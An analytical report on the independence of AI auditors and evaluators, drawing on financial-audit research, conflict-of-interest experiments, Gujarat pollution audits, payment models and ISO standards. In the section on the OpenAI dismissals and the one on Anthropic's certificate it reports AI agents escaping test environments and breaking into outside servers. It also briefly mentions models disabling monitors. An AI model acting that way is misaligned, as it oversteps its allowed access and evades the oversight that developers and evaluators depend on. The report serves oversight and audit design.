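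Both studies mostly test whether money sways auditors. The certifiers' ban rests more on the risk of self-review, so the kind of advice the auditor sold matters. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) uses detailed fee data for 1995 to 2000 to compare companies that later had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that didn't. Designing a client's financial information systems and doing its internal audits both create an obvious self-review threat, but neither was significantly associated with corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections. The only services associated with more corrections were those in an unspecified category.

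This counts against the self-review argument but doesn't refute it. Only about 5% of public companies were buying information-system services from their auditors by the late 1990s, so even a real effect would have been hard to detect. Other studies listed by Quick and colleagues have mixed results. A 2012 study linked internal audit work by the external auditor to a lower risk of misleading accounts, while a 2014 study found weaker loss reserves at insurers whose auditors also did their actuarial work. Loss reserves are estimates of future claims, so those auditors were checking a judgement their own firm had helped to make. Writing a developer's AI risk assessment and then auditing it seems closer to the actuarial case than to tax advice.

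### Small effects and suspicious investors

Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. Most found no significant effect of non-audit fees on actual audit quality. Of the 19 studies they list on going-concern opinions, ten found no effect and four found that auditors with high non-audit fees did worse. In the other five, the result varied with factors such as the type of service, the period or the auditor's experience.

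A meta-analysis, *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, combined 42 studies and found a correlation of 0.02 between higher non-audit fees and worse financial reporting. The correlation was statistically significant, but it would account for only about 0.04% of the variation in reporting quality between companies. When the analysis used the total fee instead of the share paid for non-audit services, the correlation fell to 0.009 and was no longer significant.

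An average this small doesn't rule out serious harm in a few cases. Most clients in most years have nothing serious to hide, so their auditors' independence is barely tested. For a frontier developer, the auditor's behavior matters most in the year when an honest report would delay a valuable model.

The evidence on appearances is stronger. Most studies in the review that looked at investors and lenders found that these groups trusted a company's accounts less when its auditor earned high fees for other services. In several, share prices responded less to such companies' profit announcements. Investors may have thought worse of companies that needed a lot of consulting, rather than doubting the auditor. But surveys and experiments in the review also found distrust, and people who knew little about accounting tended to be the most suspicious.

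This supports ISO's argument that a certifier has to look impartial as well as be impartial. Quick and colleagues conclude that restrictions on advice can be justified by their effect on confidence, but not on actual audit quality. They support banning particular services but consider a general ban on advising audit clients unnecessarily strict. The ban on certifiers offering management-system consultancy goes further still, since it covers companies they don't audit.

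### Why the studies disagree

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so researchers use indirect measures, all of which have faults. Large discretionary accruals may reflect manipulation or an unusual year. The absence of a going-concern warning may be correct if the auditor's consultants helped rescue a struggling company. Later corrections to the accounts are better evidence that an audit failed, but they are rare. In one study, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found some support for both hypotheses, because auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer going-concern warnings but gave them more accurately.

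The findings can also depend on how researchers measure fees. A company that pays its auditor $10,000 for the audit and $10,000 for advice has the same fee ratio as one that pays $10 million for each, though the second is a much more valuable client. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners* describes a study of more than 5,000 company-years from 2000 and 2001. Quick and colleagues summarise the study as linking high non-audit fees to lower audit quality when the researchers used the ratio, and to higher quality when they used other measures of the client's importance.

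The hardest problem is that companies choose whether to buy advice. A company going through a merger may buy a lot of advice and also have unusual accruals, which would make the advice look harmful. Advice would look helpful if the companies that hire their auditors to improve their accounts are the ones that already take those accounts seriously. Researchers can adjust for a company's size, debts and growth, but not for its managers' honesty.

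*Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality* (Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2013) uses data from 1978 to 1980, an earlier period when American companies had to disclose the fees they paid their auditors for non-audit services. Auditors were then competing fiercely on price, and their consulting and audit businesses were closely integrated, so bias should have been easier to find. Instead, companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors, especially information services, had better financial reporting. The researchers acknowledged that companies that wanted good accounts may have been more likely to buy those services.

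Some researchers have avoided part of the difficulty by studying fees that auditors hadn't yet earned. Auditors can't have learned anything from work they haven't started, so any effect should come from the hope of winning it. One study, listed by Quick and colleagues, found that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act there was more earnings management at companies that later bought services from their auditor. It found no such effect after the Act. It also found no effect on going-concern opinions or corrections, so the evidence is limited. Still, it suggests that a rule against selling advice after an audit, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, addresses a real temptation.

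The change after Sarbanes-Oxley also makes it harder to interpret the many recent studies that found no effect. The Act had by then banned the services that worried Congress most, so if the remaining services did little harm, that may be because the ban worked.

### What Enron can and can't prove

Enron is the usual example of consulting corrupting an audit. Arthur Andersen earned about as much from Enron for other services as for the audit, according to *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*. The paper quotes the accounting scholars DeFond and Francis, who put the sum at $26 million but saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the non-audit work had caused Andersen's problems with the audit.

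Enron's even split between audit and other fees was ordinary at the time. The average company in Frankel and colleagues' sample had a similar split, and very few companies in that sample collapsed as Enron did. The audit fee alone would have given Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy, and a ban on consulting would have left that fee in place. Blaming the consulting would require knowing what Andersen's auditors would have done without it.

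Koh and colleagues recount that in 1979 Andersen's chairman, Harvey Kapnick, proposed splitting the firm into separate auditing and consulting businesses because he expected the regulator to require it soon. His partners were so hostile to the idea that he retired within weeks. This shows that people inside the firm took the conflict of interest seriously 20 years before Enron, but it doesn't show that the conflict ruined the Enron audit.

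### Sincere bias

Experiments avoid the problem of client selection because the researcher decides who gets which role. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. Half the auditors imagined working for the company whose accounts they were judging, and half for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and the others 21%.

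The difference is striking because the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But nobody in the experiment gave advice, so it shows the effect of whom an auditor works for.

Two further experiments more closely resembled advising a client first and judging later. In each, 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers worked in groups of four on the sale of an invented company. Each group had a buyer and a seller, each with an agent who commented on their valuation and recommended a price. The agents then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's true value, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

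In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They had nothing to gain by exaggerating in private and could lose the bonus, so they apparently believed their own figures. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were about $4 million below the experts'.

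Changing how the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Even those on a flat fee were biased. In the other experiment, it also made no significant difference whether agents spent a few minutes getting to know their client or never met them. More than half the agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter were right.

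If this holds for real assessors, it undermines a basic step in the accountancy model, in which a firm asks its own staff whether earlier advice might affect their judgement. Their answers will be honest but much too reassuring. Threatening punishment may not help much either, because people can't easily correct a bias they don't notice. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called the gradual version of this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*.

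The experiments show that a person who has taken a side finds it hard to become neutral, which supports keeping former advisers off an audit. They are less helpful on whether to ban whole firms, because they didn't test whether an adviser's colleagues would be biased too, and certifiers and accountants disagree on that point. The agents were also amateurs with no licence to lose, and they were arguing over a price. A consultant who writes an AI policy has a different kind of stake in it, perhaps a stronger one.

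### Does disclosure help?

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. But evaluators can't fully disclose a bias that is unconscious. They can report that they worked for a developer, but they don't know how far this has shifted their findings.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it better, and earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers had a reason to push the guess upwards. Participants who learned of this conflict didn't discount the advice nearly enough. These advisers also exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict, partly because they expected people to discount their advice and partly because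 the warning seemed to excuse them.

The same researchers studied both motives further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sah repeated that work in 2019 and, like Cain and colleagues, found little or no sign that disclosure changed how people used the advice they received.

Results of disclosure outside the laboratory are mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, cite research on American laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment, and fewer doctors received larger sums. Deck and Tracy's own experiment also used coin jars, but their advisers had reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

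Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando make a case for disclosure in auditing too, arguing that once American companies had to publish their auditors' fees, a ban on joint services would add little. Their argument is less convincing because Koh and colleagues found no fall in the quality of accounts after the earlier disclosure rule ended in 1982.

Model evaluators can publish methods and data for others to check, whereas a person looking at a jar of coins in these experiments has little to go on except the adviser's word. Disclosure should therefore work best when the report is open, because sceptics then know where to look, and worst when it is heavily redacted, like METR's October assessment of Anthropic. AEF-1 would be more useful if it set stricter rules on ties for heavily redacted reports, rather than just calling for disclosure of both ties and redactions.

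### Applying this to AI

All these findings come from financial audits, laboratory tasks and medicine. None of the studies measured how advice affects a management-system certificate or a model evaluation. Bak-Coleman's examples come from AI, but they don't measure this effect either.

Advice may do more harm in AI than in financial auditing. DeFond and colleagues attributed auditors' good behaviour to fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations, but an AI certifier has less reason to fear either while few outsiders can tell a bad audit from a good one. A consultancy may also write most of a small company's AI management system, and if it then audited the company, it would mostly be examining its own work. But the knowledge gained from advising a client may also be more useful in AI, because an outsider could need weeks to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models.

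An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would prepare realistic AI management systems with planted faults, such as a monitor that nobody reads or a release threshold that staff can waive. They would then assign auditors at random to one of four groups:

- auditors who had advised on the system themselves
- colleagues of the advisers, from the same firm
- outsiders who had received a full briefing on the system
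- outsiders with no briefing

Each auditor would write a report for the client and give the researchers a private list of faults, with a bonus for accuracy. The private lists would show what the auditors had noticed, and comparing them with the reports would show what they had chosen to leave out. If the advisers' colleagues did as well as the briefed outsiders, that would support the accountants' practice of sending a different team. If the colleagues did as badly as the advisers, the case for banning the whole firm would be much stronger.

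A study of moderate size could be enough. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of planted faults that auditors report would take just under 400 faults in each group, or about 20 audits with 20 faults each. In practice it would take more, because an auditor who misses one fault is likely to miss others. Researchers could test model evaluators in a similar way, using models trained to misbehave.

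The same experiment could test the cooling-off period by having some advisers return after six months, a year or two years. The certifiers' two-year wait seems to be only a convention, and existing research doesn't show whether it is long enough. In their experiments, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked people to judge neutrally soon after taking a side, so the results can't show how quickly the bias fades. Most of the fee studies don't show this either, because they compare audits with advice sold at about the same time.

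A single fixed period probably can't suit every threat. The self-review threat may last as long as the client uses the adviser's work, while the financial tie could end with the final invoice, or continue indefinitely if the firm hopes to be hired again.

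## Does it matter more who chooses and pays the assessor?

An assessor that has never sold a client any advice can still lose that client by writing a harsh report. The ban on certifiers doing consultancy doesn't change this, because the client still picks the certifier, pays it and can go elsewhere when the contract ends. The evidence on how this affects assessments comes from other trades. In one of them, researchers changed who chose and paid the assessors, then checked the reports against the facts.

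### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up a system of environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. Even so, plants typically paid about $480 for an audit, when a proper one at a textile mill, the most common type of plant, would have cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

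Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new four-part system and left the other 240 under the old one.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
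- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough for a full audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

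If the 20% chance of a re-check applied independently to each visit, an auditor who invented the readings from ten visits would have an 89% chance of being re-checked at least once.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for fine particles in boiler smoke, and 73% as only just within it. The re-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

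Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So even if better auditors volunteered for the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. It came mostly from cleaner wastewater at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator seldom cut off a plant's power or threatened to close it for being slightly over the limit, but took one of these steps in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

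The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated drop. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each one separately would have taken a much larger sample.

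Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the re-checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still be tempted to skip the laboratory work. An auditor paid more but never re-checked could keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

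When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants. This suggests that rewarding accuracy helped in its own right, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because something else could have changed at the same time.

The old system already had a three-year limit and the threat of losing a licence, yet auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. Rotating assessors therefore seems to achieve little when the client picks each new one and nobody checks the work.

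Some of this would be hard to copy in AI. A pollution reading has a right answer, and a second team can measure the same chimney. A second team could also repeat a test of how often a model helps with a cyberattack, if the developer had kept that version of the model. But no test can settle whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so re-checks would guard against bad measurements more than bad judgements. Duflo and colleagues also note that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a frontier developer certainly would.

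### Garages, factories and bonds

Drivers in New York State can choose which garage tests their car's emissions, but the state fixes the price, so garages can't win customers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, and by slightly more after adjustment for the car's model, age and mileage. Only about 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor let through roughly one more car for every 100 that should have failed.

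Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. New garages were the most likely to become more lenient in response to competition.

A fixed fee evidently doesn't remove the pressure if the client can hire someone else. The finding is also a problem for governments that want more AI auditors. A larger supply would reduce the shortage of expertise, but it would also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient auditor, perhaps among new firms that need their first clients.

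However, the garages also sold repairs, and keeping a customer's repair business was worth far more than the test fee. A ban on testing and repairing the same cars might also have reduced the leniency. The study shows that customer choice and side sales can do harm together, but not which does more.

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to inspect working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 such audits, carried out by one company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. It compared audits of the same factory and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, so factories with violations to hide could rarely make that choice themselves.

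Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. Changing who pays wouldn't remove this effect of familiarity. Better-trained teams reported more violations, which suggests that some auditors were missing problems because they lacked skill. But nobody re-checked these factories, so the researchers had to infer leniency from the counts.

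Investors once paid credit-rating agencies to judge how likely borrowers were to repay their debts. In the early 1970s, the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it expected higher fees or because the bond was weaker.

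Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. Bonsall (2014) argues in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more private information. In that study, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than those paid by investors. Bonsall therefore interprets the higher ratings as better informed.

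A developer might likewise tell more to an assessor it has hired. But an assessor can have deep access without a fee, as METR does at Anthropic, and a law can require a developer to open its files to an assessor paid by someone else. The possible benefit that Bonsall identifies is therefore only a weak reason to keep the auditee-pays model, and a better reason to secure access separately.

These studies suggest that who chooses and pays the assessor matters more than whether the assessor also gives advice, at least where nobody checks the assessor's work. The effect in Gujarat was large and came from a randomised experiment, whereas the research on consulting fees found a correlation of about 0.02 with worse accounts. The comparison is rough because many of Gujarat's auditors had barely been doing the job, while an accountancy firm that is inspected and has a reputation to protect has less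 room to get worse. No study has compared a ban on advice with a change in who pays.

### Other ways to choose and pay AI assessors

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to the auditee-pays model, including payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, pools run by regulators, industry levies, and combinations of these. It describes insurers and regulators as especially promising but doesn't recommend any one model, because evidence is so limited. The table adds two options that change how the assessor is appointed without changing who pays.

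| Scheme | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund chooses and pays | One developer rewarding or replacing its own assessor | Developers as a group cutting the fund's money |
| A third party assigns the assessor, and the developer pays | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Bargaining over the fee and the scope |
| Insurers choose and pay | Dependence on the developer's fee | The insurer's wish to sell policies; little interest in uninsured harm |
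| Government chooses and pays | Commercial dependence on developers | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| Business users pay | Dependence on the developer's fee | Users' focus on their own risks; little power to demand access |
| Fixed term with limits on dismissal | Fear of losing the contract during the work | The developer's first choice; hope of other contracts |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time of writing. The fund would select and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

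The weak point is that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would bring the founders together and provide the first money. Because there would be only a handful of contributors, a company that disliked a report could do serious damage by leaving. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, even a small one could pay for far more auditing than takes place now.

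Random assignment would need some adjustment for AI. The draw would have to be limited to firms qualified in the relevant subject, so that a biology specialist isn't sent to examine a developer's cybersecurity, and each assignment could last perhaps three years. A developer should be able to object to an assessor that has a real conflict or poor security, but somebody else should rule on the objection. Otherwise the developer could keep objecting until only the most lenient firm was left. Whoever assigns the assessor should also set the fee, because clients can otherwise bargain it down below the cost of the audit, as they did in Gujarat.

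Insurers have a financial reason to measure risk accurately (see the earlier discussion of AIUC). But a developer that chooses its own insurer can shop for one that sends undemanding assessors, instead of shopping for the assessors directly. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that AI could cause harm on a global scale, unlike the local accidents that motor insurers deal with. They want liability laws that make clear who would pay for such harm.

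A government that pays the assessor can also require developers to give it access, which no private payer can do. But the government may want a domestic company to succeed, or rely on that company's models for defence, and so prefer a mild report. A levy fixed in law would protect the assessor's budget better than an annual vote, though officials would still choose the assessor.

Fixed terms are the easiest change, since a developer and an assessor could agree to them now. The contract could require full payment in advance and allow early dismissal only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, with an outsider deciding whether the reason was genuine. Credit-rating agencies accepted part of this in a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general that required payment up front. Issuers could no longer withhold the fee over a disappointing rating, but they could still take their next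 bond to another agency. An AI assessor on a single, non-renewable term would face the same pressure if it hoped to work for other developers, because there are few of them and they would all see its report.

These proposals focus more on how evaluators are paid and chosen than on re-checks of their work, which may have been just as important in Gujarat. The proposed "auditor of auditors" could do these re-checks, for example by having a second team repeat a randomly chosen fifth of an evaluator's tests.

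### Pressure without a fee

An unpaid evaluator, like METR at Anthropic, still needs the developer's permission to come back, and neither a pooled fund nor disclosure under AEF-1 would change that. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this dependence may pressure assessors to soften or avoid unwelcome findings.

A developer can apply this pressure without threatening anyone. In January 2026, according to the same paper, outside evaluators usually had between a few days and a few weeks for their tests, and rarely got access more than a few weeks before a launch. Some could send very few questions, or found that the developer had updated the model halfway through. Such problems can happen innocently, but a developer can also be slow to fix them for an evaluator it dislikes. The evaluator would struggle to tell whether a delay was deliberate, or to prove it to anyone else.

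Contracts add to the imbalance. The paper found that developers and evaluators almost always negotiated their terms in private, including the scope of the work and the right to publish. An evaluator that objects to a clause doesn't know whether its competitors accepted the same one, and may accept it for fear that they did. METR and Transluce have since published many of their terms, which other evaluators can cite until standard terms exist.

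A legal right of access solves only part of the problem if the developer still chooses the assessor. Auditors in Illinois will have this right from 2028, but the developer will hire them and can switch to a different auditor the following year. When the European Commission appoints experts under the AI Act, it chooses the assessor and controls the access, so the developer has much less to bargain with.

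### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who know which records to ask for and which official descriptions are out of date, but the developer controls those employees' jobs. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how much this could matter.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story of 9 October, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no more specific reason.

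The three researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

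These accounts don't settle who was right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person's job includes talking to an evaluator. But a rule about sensitive information can also be a pretext for dismissal, because nearly everything an evaluator needs to know about an unreleased model is sensitive.

The dismissals could affect later evaluations whichever account is correct. The researchers feared that OpenAI's internal and public communications about them had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer who has read that a colleague lost his job over his dealings with METR may answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. The evaluator might never learn what the engineer left out, and changing its fee or contract would not recover that information.

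OpenAI's embedded assessments began to take shape a month later, so the risk was practical. The developer and the evaluator could agree in writing, before an evaluation starts, which staff may speak to the evaluator, what they may share and how. Staff who followed those rules would have a defence. The developer could also promise to tell the evaluator if it disciplined anyone who had taken part, and let an outsider with access to the file decide whether that person had broken a written rule. In a case like this, the outsider could publish the decision without revealing the information OpenAI wanted to protect.

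## What an impartial assessment can show about a frontier model

An assessor's report can mislead people even if the assessor has a guaranteed budget, no ties to the developer and nothing to lose from an unwelcome finding. This can happen if the assessment covered a narrower question than readers think, or if the assessor saw only a small part of the evidence. Both management-system certificates and tests of models can mislead in these ways.

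### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic holds an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which it announced on 13 January 2025. Schellman Compliance issued the certificate, and ANAB accredited Schellman (Anthropic, 2025). The audit took place before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, so Schellman couldn't have followed that standard's final AI-specific rules.

Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for managing risks, and listed rigorous testing of its systems as part of that framework. The auditors examine the company's process for testing models, not the models themselves, though a customer could take Anthropic's statement to mean that its models had passed rigorous tests. According to NABCB's checklist, ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls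 that its own risk assessment calls for, and whether it has met the objectives it set for the system.

The qualifications auditors need reflect this focus on process. An auditor must have four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year needs to relate to AI. Someone with that background can check whether a developer ran the biology test its procedure requires, but a different specialist is needed to judge whether the test was hard enough.

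Anthropic's announcement doesn't state the certificate's scope and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certification but not its scope. An Anthropic help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the company's programming interface, lists ISO/IEC 42001 and sends users of consumer plans to another page. This division may reflect the certificate's scope, but a help page doesn't define what the auditors examined.

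Other companies name the products their certificates cover. The certificate held by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. Google lists its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. ServiceNow, a business software company, describes its scope as "limited to" the management system that supports its own AI products. Customers can already use all of these products. A developer using this kind of scope could leave out a model that only its own researchers use, even if that model was its most dangerous. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, but this may not help if the company never submitted the unreleased model for certification. A large customer could ask for a wider scope before signing a contract.

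Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers Azure AI Foundry Models, which include models made by OpenAI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. The certified management system is Microsoft's, so the certificate doesn't show how OpenAI trained those models or tested them before release.

Even a certificate with a wide scope would reveal little about dangerous capabilities. Google points out that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not mandate specific AI controls", so a developer doesn't have to test, for example, whether its model can help with biological weapons. Anthropic already had its certificate when it reported that Claude models had got into other organisations' systems from test environments. A certified company can have such failures as long as it has a process for handling them, so they don't show that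 the audit was poor.

The certificate is still useful to a business customer because an outsider has checked that Anthropic assigns responsibility for AI risks, keeps records and reviews its own work. But its limits could be clearer. EY CertifyPoint (2026) warned on a quality-management certificate for Google that it wasn't expressing "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", because certification relies on samples. AI certifiers could print the same warning and state whether the scope includes unreleased models.

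### Which standard would suit a model evaluator?

An evaluator that tests models could also seek accreditation, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems. Three other standards might fit, and their rules on advice differ.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, suits tests that produce a measurement, such as how often a model breaks into a practice computer network. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods work and that it controls risks to its impartiality, but it doesn't forbid the laboratory to advise clients. An accredited laboratory could therefore test a model and sell advice on fixing it, as long as it could show that the advice didn't affect the results.

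ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine something and decide whether it meets requirements, often using professional judgement. An inspector might check whether, on a given day, a developer's safeguards were working as described. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), inspectors must understand the defects that can arise when people use a product, and their pay must not influence the results.

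The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorted inspection bodies by independence. A Type A body was independent of the parties involved and couldn't help design, make, supply or maintain the items it inspected. A Type B body inspected only for the organisation it belonged to. A Type C body could work for outside customers and also design or supply the items, if different people did the inspecting. The new edition, published on 27 March 2026, reduced these to Type A and Type non-A (ISO, 2026). UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* gives inspection bodies three years to move to it.

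This standard might appeal to an evaluator because, as NATA notes, one body can meet different independence requirements for different activities. An evaluator could be Type A for most of its inspections and non-A when inspecting safeguards it had helped to build. The new edition also provides for bodies that inspect for the company they belong to, so a developer's own safety team could in principle seek accreditation. A reader would need to know the body's type, because "accredited inspection body" alone wouldn't show that the inspector was independent of the developer.

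ISO/IEC 17029 is for bodies that check claims. BBSQ's *Conformity assessment* (2022), a draft Bahamian standard with the same text, lists AI as a possible new use. The standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about the past is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about the future is plausible. An assessor with complete logs could verify that no model disabled its monitor between January and June. But many of the most important claims about frontier models concern the future. If a developer claims that its next model won't help a beginner make a biological weapon, the assessor can only examine the assumptions and methods behind the claim and decide whether it is reasonable.

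Claims also have to be clear enough for different assessors to evaluate consistently, which would rule out "our models are safe". The standard is general, so an assessor also needs a programme, a set of detailed rules for its field. An AI programme could specify which kinds of advice disqualify an assessor, such as helping the developer write the claim.

| Standard | What the evaluator reports | Advice to the client |
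|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | A measurement, such as a success rate | Not banned; the laboratory must control the risk |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Whether an item meets requirements | Depends on the type of independence |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Whether a claim is true or plausible | The body must manage threats to impartiality; a programme can add bans |

ISO/IEC 17029 seems the best fit for safety audits of frontier developers, because *Frontier AI Auditing* defines such audits partly as verifying developers' safety and security claims. An auditor could use laboratory tests as evidence, since the standard allows verifiers to draw on other assessments.

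None of this would make the underlying tests good. Accrediting an evaluator would show that it could run a test properly, but not that the test measured the danger. Inspectors of physical equipment can usually trace their measurements to international units such as the metre. Where that's impossible, NATA says they need another suitable reference, such as an agreed method. Evaluators have no widely accepted reference for measuring deception, although the shared methods that national AI institutes are developing could eventually provide one. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British institute wrote before it changed its name in February 2025, described the science as "too nascent" for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

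### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. In January 2026 the paper called this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommended this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible and called for research and trials to make them feasible.

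An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at AAL-4. At any lower level, a competent, impartial audit can still reach the wrong conclusion because the developer hid something. This matters most if governments want auditors to confirm that a developer has kept a promise it would profit from breaking, such as a promise to slow down.

METR's work at Anthropic roughly illustrates the first two levels. Its September evaluation resembles AAL-1, because it relied mostly on material that Anthropic supplied. Its later study inside the company is closer to AAL-2, but it mainly examined the pace of research, so it wasn't a general audit of the company's safety.

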